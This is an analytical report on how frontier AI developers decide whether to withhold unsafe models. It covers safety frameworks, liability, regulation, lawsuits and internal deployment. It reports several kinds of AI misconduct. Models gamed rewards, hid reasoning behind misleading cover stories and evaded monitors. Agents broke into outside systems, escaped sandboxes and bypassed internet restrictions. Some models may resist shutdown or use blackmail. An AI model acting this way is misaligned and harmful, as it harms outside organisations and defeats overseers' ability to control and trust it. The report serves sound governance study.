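Some insiders have objected to a company's general conduct rather than to a particular release. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that its safety culture had taken a "backseat" to new products. TIME's *Two Former OpenAI Employees On the Need for Whistleblower Protections* reports that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the following month for a "right to warn" the public about dangers. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing the safest AI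 systems. Staff at leading AI companies had already shared concerns privately for a report commissioned by the State Department, and one described a "lax approach to safety" at their own company. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* quotes a co-author of that report comparing frontier development to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round encourages players to try another.

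Most of the employees who gave those warnings were worried about more powerful systems still to come, so the models of 2024 could not have shown them right or wrong. A sceptic could still reasonably point out that no catastrophe followed and say that worried employees have been wrong before. The complaints do show that people inside these companies disagree about how much care is enough, and that those who want more have sometimes lost the argument.

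In early 2026, Anthropic refused on safety grounds to do what the Defense Department wanted. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the department cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from getting a frontier model. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, so it may have attached conditions, though critics say the agreement leaves broad room for military use.

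### Other reasons to hold a model back

A company may hold back a model for reasons unrelated to danger, and outsiders can't always tell. The largest models are expensive to run, so a company with too few chips to serve millions of users has a commercial reason to limit access to a few dozen rich customers. Citing safety also makes the company look better than admitting a shortage. Restricting Mythos to selected organizations would look the same from outside under either explanation. The timing of wider access could help distinguish them. A company short of chips should widen access when it gets more of them or can run the model more cheaply, while a company worried about misuse should wait for better safeguards or for defenders to finish their repairs, but these conditions may be met at about the same time.

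Publicity is another possible motive, because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. This explanation fits GPT-2 and Mythos better than GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI was unlikely to attract customers by saying that its newest model misleads them. Even so, OpenAI made that announcement the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while it was calling for the industry to slow down. Publicly holding back the model may have helped its case, whatever its reason for doing so.

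A developer can keep a model unreleased for reasons other than danger to customers, as Anthropic did with Model 2. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described Model 2 as noticeably better than its existing models at many internal tasks and said it had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data.

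Most decisions of this kind never become public. The known cases would understate a company's caution if it had quietly dropped a dangerous project, and overstate it if it had overruled a worried tester without anyone outside hearing of it. We know about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to publish a report, about GPT-6.1 Astra because a newspaper found out, and about the testers' unease over GPT-4o because the update failed publicly. OpenAI might never have mentioned that unease if the update had been a little less sycophantic. The ratio of known holds to known releases is therefore not a reliable measure of how often developers show restraint.

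None of the announced holds was a decision to permanently abandon a line of models. Perhaps no model has yet been dangerous enough to warrant that. People who expect developers to show restraint can reasonably argue that a short delay was the right response to a moderate danger, and that companies would hold back a catastrophic system for longer. The history since 2019 does not show whether they would, because no developer is known to have had a system that it believed would cause a catastrophe if released.

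### What employees told Axios in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the unreleased models were far more capable than anything on sale and had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

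The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and receives a reward when it passes a test. More capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it.

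Some of them thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. There was also debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A middle course would be to offer outsiders products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics, without giving them the model's full power. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) compares this approach with how both companies first deployed their most capable models.

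Employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills that they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the hardest safety work was still ahead. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed a recent model's training in order to improve security.

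Neither reply, as Mills quotes them, denies that employees hold these views. But the article is limited as evidence because it does not say how many of the sources work at the companies, what share of all employees agree with them, or which models failed which tests. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The claim about hidden reasoning has some independent support, because OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra, which is on sale, was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some cases. There is no comparable public evidence for the claim that some models may be impossible to control.

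Fortune (2026) quoted an insider in September who said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Seniority matters because junior staff rarely decide on releases. The insider thought companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

The new requirements OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned may be those the company had described on 18 November. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of that announcement, reports that OpenAI will require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training and accepts that this will slow its releases. Democratic politicians asked for more oversight in response to the Axios report. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

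Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence. They also asked for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster rivals. Neither company clearly defined when a model becomes too capable to deploy.

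## Company policies, liability, regulation and investors

Developers that held models back between 2019 and 2026 mostly did so by choice. If a developer wanted to release a model that it should hold back, its written safety policy, the threat of damages, a regulator, a judge or its owners might stop the release.

### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a developer names a few dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, tests its models, and promises extra protection once a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, an AI governance research group.

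OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could give someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before it releases the model. A model is Critical if, for example, it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, and its policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified them.

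GPT-6 Astra was the first test of the Critical rule. OpenAI slowed the model's release, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company also paused internal work on the model, which was still on hold on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the release, says that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards. The threshold appears to have slowed OpenAI down, but only until the company was satisfied that it had met its own standard.

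OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group's participation. The framework can therefore stop a release that a product team wants, but not one that the chief executive wants, unless the board steps in.

### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

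Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to treat a model as dangerous if it couldn't show that the model was safely below a threshold. If the required safeguards weren't ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was weak security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

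Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced this general promise with narrower ones. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to following those industry-wide recommendations on its own. It promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

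Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The second promise also depends on every relevant competitor, so one secretive or reckless company is enough to void it.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Restrict or withdraw the model; pause training of stronger ones | Delay a highly capable model in two situations only | No release at High; halt development at Critical |
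| If a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards | May lower its own requirements | No promise to delay | May lower its own requirements, but must stay safer than the rival |
| Who decides | Chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | The same two, plus the board and a trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Chief executive or someone he names |

Anthropic said it made the change because the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

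This is the argument that "someone else will do it anyway", represented in the inequality B > p(1 − q)L by q, the chance that somebody else causes the same disaster. Anthropic had already accepted it in a footnote to version 2.2, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without proper ones, because the extra risk from doing so "would be small". The old pledge was therefore not absolute, but the exception applied only when there was a dangerous rival. In version 3.0, Anthropic makes no promise to delay unless one of the two situations applies.

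OpenAI's version of the exception, from April 2025, has more conditions. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

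These conditions could still allow a large drop in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of requests for help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. OpenAI itself would judge how much lowering its own rate to 60% would add to the overall risk, and it could argue that the increase would be small because determined criminals will probably use the rival's model. OpenAI's model would still be safer than the rival's, but the public would face two weakly protected models.

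Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework focused on this clause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained instead that Anthropic had broken promises many people relied on when making important decisions. GovAI was more forgiving. It thought honesty about constraints was better than retaining commitments a company wouldn't follow, and that the effect of the change would depend on how Anthropic applied it and how other companies reacted.

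Both responses have merit. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives false comfort, so it is useful to know that Anthropic won't necessarily stop alone. But a safety pledge is useful only if the company keeps it when that is hard, and Anthropic dropped this one before the situation it feared arrived. In some of the racing models, a company can also slow its rivals by convincing them that it has committed to slower work, which will be harder for Anthropic now that it has rewritten one such commitment.

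Version 3.0 did add some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it must acknowledge when a risk is high even if its own contribution is small. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in running the company, must both approve the report, so either could veto it. Outside experts must also review a report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, but they can only criticize. In later updates, Anthropic (2026) gave the trust the power to approve the choice of reviewers and stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The company already had that freedom, and the statement doesn't require it to pause.

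### Why damages deter only up to what a company can pay

David Sacks and Jensen Huang would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Liability can make a dangerous release too expensive, but it doesn't block the release. It works well if the company can pay for the harm. Lawyers and economists call a defendant that can't pay all of a court's judgment "judgment-proof".

Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and the company has $1 trillion in assets. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is at most $10 billion. If a $40 billion precaution would remove the risk, the public would want the company to take it, but on financial grounds alone the company would refuse. A court could not fix this by awarding higher damages, because a company with $1 trillion pays the same whether it owes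 $10 trillion or $100 trillion.

The $1 trillion figure also overstates what a company could pay, because it can't hand its market value to victims and its share price would collapse after a disaster. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in the autumn of 2026. If it could pay only that much, its expected payment would be about $1.3 billion, and its other creditors would want a share of the money too.

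One proposed remedy is compulsory insurance. It is attractive because it works before anyone is hurt. A company that couldn't find an insurer couldn't legally release its model, and insurers would have a financial reason to demand better tests. But insurers can run out of money too. They paid roughly $140 billion for all the world's natural catastrophes in 2024, so they could not cover a $10 trillion loss. American law makes the owners of nuclear reactors insure themselves through a shared pool, but caps their liability at about $16 billion per accident, leaving larger losses to the victims or the government. Compulsory insurance for AI might come with a similar cap, which would weaken insurers' incentive to demand better tests.

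Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed making companies pay punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. The company survives a near miss, so it can still pay. In the example above, the company's expected payment is $90 billion too low. If the release has a 20% chance of causing a near miss, punitive damages of $450 billion would make up the difference (20% of $450 billion is $90 billion). If the chance is only 5%, the damages would have to be $1.8 trillion, which is more than the company has. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that are likely to cause smaller accidents first, and does little about a system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage.

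American courts would also have trouble awarding such sums. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. Weil's proposal might cover events like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If that break-in had cost the victim $10 million (an invented figure), punitive damages would usually be limited to about $90 million, which is trivial for OpenAI. Large penalties for near misses would also give companies a strong reason to hide them, so the proposal needs a law requiring companies to report incidents.

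The European Union has made it easier for victims to sue. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These powers partly address Askell and colleagues' worry that AI models are too hard to understand for lawsuits to work.

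The directive won't make a bankrupt company pay, though. It also lets companies avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member country removes that defense. The defense might cover a fault that every available test missed, which is the kind Carlsmith worries about most.

### What regulators can do before and after a release

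None of the three laws below requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model.

| Law | In force | Before release | After release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Developer must assess and reduce serious risks | European Commission can test the model, demand safeguards, or have it restricted or withdrawn | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
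| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developer must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Developer must report serious incidents; attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developer must publish a safety framework | Developer must report incidents within 72 hours; attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

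Only the European Commission can have a model taken off the market, and only in the EU. Its fines are large enough to matter, since a company with $50 billion in yearly sales could owe $1.5 billion. The American penalties are much smaller. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi.

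New York's legislature approved a stronger bill in June 2025. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $30 million. The governor then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The ban would have been the clearest American rule against releasing unsafe AI, which LeCun says developers will avoid doing anyway.

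GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws. California's SB 53 makes companies' own promises more binding, because a large developer that breaks its published framework can be fined. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer that wanted to release a model its policy prohibited could loosen the policy first. Anthropic also uses a separate document to comply with SB 53, so California might have no power to enforce the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

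The three laws may still help by making developers disclose information. A developer that has to report incidents will find it harder to hide a near miss, and a false statement about catastrophic risk becomes a legal problem as well as an embarrassment. But in California, a company that has described a danger honestly and followed its own policy can go ahead with a release.

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary promises. President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but nobody can enforce it in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave four outside organizations access to its internal models and records, partly to meet its commitments under the accord. Apollo Research will examine whether models, including some unreleased ones, could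 covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

These assessors can find faults that OpenAI missed, which helps with recognizing danger. OpenAI has said that reports will follow, and a damning one would make a release awkward. But ITPro does not mention any power to veto a release, and OpenAI can leave the scheme because it is voluntary.

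### Lawsuits that ask a judge to stop development

A judge can order a company to stop before harm happens, which damages can't do. Such an order, called an injunction, doesn't depend on how much money the company has. Several plaintiffs asked for one in 2026.

On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* names the groups as the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative. They are asking the court to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models long enough for safety measures to catch up, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*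 notes that this is a request, not an order, so nothing has changed yet for the companies or their customers.

The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and they accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the public. Private plaintiffs can use the unfair practices law only if they have lost money or property themselves. The groups say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work, and California's highest court has accepted diverted resources as a loss of this kind. They will probably find it hardest to persuade a judge to halt a whole line of research over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. As evidence of past harm, they cite incidents in which models escaped their test environments and attacked government websites.

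Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the defendants. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the complaint cites remarks by Dario Amodei and Elon Musk about AI's potential to destroy civilization. If the argument succeeds, companies whose leaders speak frankly about the danger will be easier to sue than those whose leaders deny it, and lawyers may advise executives to say less.

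State governments have made narrower requests, all against OpenAI. Florida sued in June over harm to children and asked the judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times. In October eight other states asked for financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. California sued in November, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

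OpenAI responded to Florida's lawsuit by saying it had already paused training of its most capable models. IT之家 reports that the pause lasted 11 days and that OpenAI ordered it after a model in training got around network restrictions on 20 September. Since OpenAI was responding to its own incident, the pause isn't evidence that the lawsuit worked.

Even a complete victory for the nonprofits would bind only five companies. Other developers, including those in China, could continue, though they might need years to catch up if the five are far enough ahead. The politics may also change, because Democrats who want to regulate AI won control of Congress in the November elections.

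### What Anthropic told its investors

In late October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the prospectus runs to 335 pages and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models might resist being shut down or use blackmail to stay in operation.

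Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves, since investors can't easily claim later that nobody warned them. A long list is therefore weak evidence that a company will be careful, but specific statements are more informative. Anthropic said that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee it will identify every capability it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In an earlier draft, described in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company admitted that models' awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". LeCun's prediction depends on developers realizing that a system is unsafe, and Anthropic, a leading developer, tells investors that it might not.

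Anthropic said less about what it would give up for safety. The draft called safety work "resource-intensive" and its financial returns unclear, but gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. According to Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing*, the company also told investors that new models drive its revenue and that continuous launches are "inherent to remaining at the frontier". thezvi reads the final version to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That position matches version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy.

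Anthropic's computing contracts make slowing down more expensive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company agreed to pay Elon Musk's SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is delivered, which it expected in December 2026. That payment to one supplier is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Most of these costs are fixed, while revenue varies with customers' use, and the company warned that slower growth could strain its finances. A delay that lost it customers would therefore hurt it more than it would have a few years earlier. In the inequality, the contracts increase B, the gain from releasing now.

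Anthropic's legal structure allows it to give up profit for the sake of safety. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct. Directors who withheld a profitable model for safety reasons would have a good defense if shareholders sued. But only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, so members of the public couldn't use it to challenge the release of a dangerous model.

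Ordinary shareholders will have little say in how cautious Anthropic is. According to thezvi, a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and together with the employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That would presumably weaken the trust's veto over risk reports. The share structure also protects the founders from investors who want faster releases, so whether it helps or harms safety should depend on whether the founders are more cautious than the market.

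Investors could still influence Anthropic by selling their shares or refusing to buy new ones, which would make it harder to raise money for the next model. They would be more likely to do this after an accident than before one. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. That risk gives its shareholders a financial reason to want its competitors regulated too.

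## Whether keeping a system inside the company makes it safe

OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as an "internal-only research model" about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model from the public, which is what people usually mean by holding back an unsafe system, did not protect Hugging Face.

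### How an unreleased model can do harm

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, customers use it too. A company that withholds a model from the public skips only external deployment.

Training is risky partly because the company doesn't yet know how the model will behave, and partly because training can make its behavior worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked what appeared to be other companies' systems, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building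 bioweapons. Anthropic's publicly available models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment concentrated flaws that are normally scattered through training, but when Anthropic checked its real training tasks in April 2026, it still flagged more than 10% of the sets for problems such as cheating and broken tasks.

Internal use brings other risks. According to IT之家, employees can give a model access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and computing infrastructure, and OpenAI accepts that this raises the risk. An employee's assistant may help write the code that trains the next model, whereas a customer's assistant normally has no access to that code. A model with a hidden fault could pass it on to the next model or weaken the systems meant to catch it. This is plausible, since in July OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's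 own research clusters.

A company may also run a model internally without the protections it applies to customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026. Testers sometimes need to remove safeguards to learn what the model can do without them. The model is then at its most dangerous while nobody outside the company can use it.

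Someone could also steal the model and run a copy without monitoring. Withholding the model does little to prevent this, because its weights are on the company's servers whether or not customers can use it. Anthropic says that by early April 2026 its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because its Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

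Finally, a company that keeps a model to itself also keeps most of the benefits. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, a mathematician at Anthropic has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with help from an unreleased Claude model. Anyone can read a published proof, but a company could keep secret a new drug design or a way into a bank's computers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access already lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. If a company kept those tools to itself, it could gain a large advantage over its rivals, its customers and even governments, which would be worrying even if the model did exactly what the company wanted.

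### Why a company may use a model it won't sell

In the inequality B > p(1 − q)L, B is what a developer gains by going ahead. For a finished model, B includes the income from customers and the model's value to the company's own work. A company that decides not to sell the model gives up only the income.

Anthropic's Model 2 shows how valuable a model can be to a company that hasn't released it. Staff use it for coding and data generation, and Axios reports that it also carries out tasks by itself. This work can help the company build a later model that it does sell, though researchers disagree about how much such help speeds up development. Withholding a model may even make it more useful inside the company, because rivals can't study it and the computing power that would have served customers is available for research.

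Using a model only internally can also look much safer than selling it, because doing so protects fairly well against misuse by customers. It does little about misalignment. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of causing a disaster because criminals buy access to it, and a 1% chance of causing one through misalignment, wherever it runs. Refusing to sell it cuts the total risk from about 4% to 1%. If the two figures are reversed, refusing to sell it cuts the risk only to 3%.

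The company has some reason to stop using a misaligned model, since a model that ignores its instructions is a poor assistant for engineers too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that OpenAI paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after they tried it and saw failures that the company's tests had missed. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) reports that in one case the model spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment, then posted a public request on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although its instructions were to share its results on the company's messaging system.

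OpenAI wrote new tests, added monitoring and gave users more control over the model. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks before it described the episode on 20 July. That same day, its investigators connected other OpenAI models to the Hugging Face attack.

### Models that reached outside systems in 2026

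The Hugging Face attack grew out of tests that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards to see how well its models could break into software. Agents in training, meaning copies of a model that each work on a task, had been exchanging messages without permission since 12 May and reaching the internet since 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

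The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July while trying to pass their test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging system. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services. The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed they would be graded on how they had found it.

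Hugging Face found the intrusion, made it public on 16 July, and told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

That announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' computers. A test environment run by another company had been connected to the internet by mistake, while the models had been told that it was not. Anthropic blamed both the setup and the models' willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. A letter from Democratic Rep. Greg Casar's office quotes Anthropic's finding that one model, Mythos 5, correctly saw that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were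 real, then convinced itself that they were simulated. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines got into a Medicare portal without authorization on 18 June and opened both public and private files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that, according to the Australian authorities, the agent did not access anyone's personal data, and that the portal does not handle medical records or payments to individuals.

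| Incident | Start | When the developer found it | Disclosure | Time from start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July, to the public | 10 days |
| Three incidents (Anthropic) | April, for the earliest | After a review began on 23 July | 30 July, to the public | About three months |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September, to the Australian government | 84 days |

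Of these incidents, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack fastest, but Hugging Face had already announced it. The companies found the others only when they reviewed their models' past activity. More cases may follow. Mediafax reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of other organizations and expects its review to take months. Many of those cases sound minor, such as agents getting past a paywall.

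None of the known incidents came close to a catastrophe. But they are evidence against the idea that a model is safe as long as the public can't use it, because these models reached outsiders' computers before their developers noticed. OpenAI took nine days to discover its part in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest incident. LeCun blamed the Hugging Face attack on poorly designed sandboxes, and Anthropic's misconfigured test environment fits his explanation. Better sandboxes would clearly help, but companies also need to notice when one fails.

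### What the companies stopped, and for how long

| Company and date | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Employees' access to a model for long tasks | Limited access resumed |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Training resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold |
| Anthropic, reported 31 August | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models; higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Most training resumed, but some high-risk tasks stayed on hold |
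| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | All training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Training resumed without internet access |

These pauses slowed research. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security work caused "great cost and delays" to research. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said researchers would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. But smaller training runs and tests continued during the August pause.

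Anthropic paused less than OpenAI did, but it had taken precautions that slowed its own work before any of these incidents became public. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began trying to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month so staff could find and fix the faulty ones. These decisions are better evidence of voluntary caution than a pause after a public embarrassment.

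On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot, even though the company had already cut its frontier training off from the live internet. Mediafax reports that monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand. OpenAI then stopped work on its most capable models and abandoned the one responsible.

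ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it ended its September pause on 1 October, after teams of its own agents had searched for weaknesses. The agents found previously unknown security flaws, but no easy way to reach the internet without the monitors noticing. OpenAI will keep training offline until its safeguards justify wider access, though Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it has not explained what would justify it. If someone orders a halt, the company says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, which should prevent another delay of two and a half hours.

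OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they will give up days or weeks of training after something goes wrong. Neither has said how much money the pauses cost or how much they slowed progress. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced on 30 November, is longer than OpenAI's August and September pauses combined, but it doesn't show whether a company would stop for a year while a rival caught up.

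### The proposal to reserve the strongest models for internal use

By November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) stresses that neither company had decided to do so.

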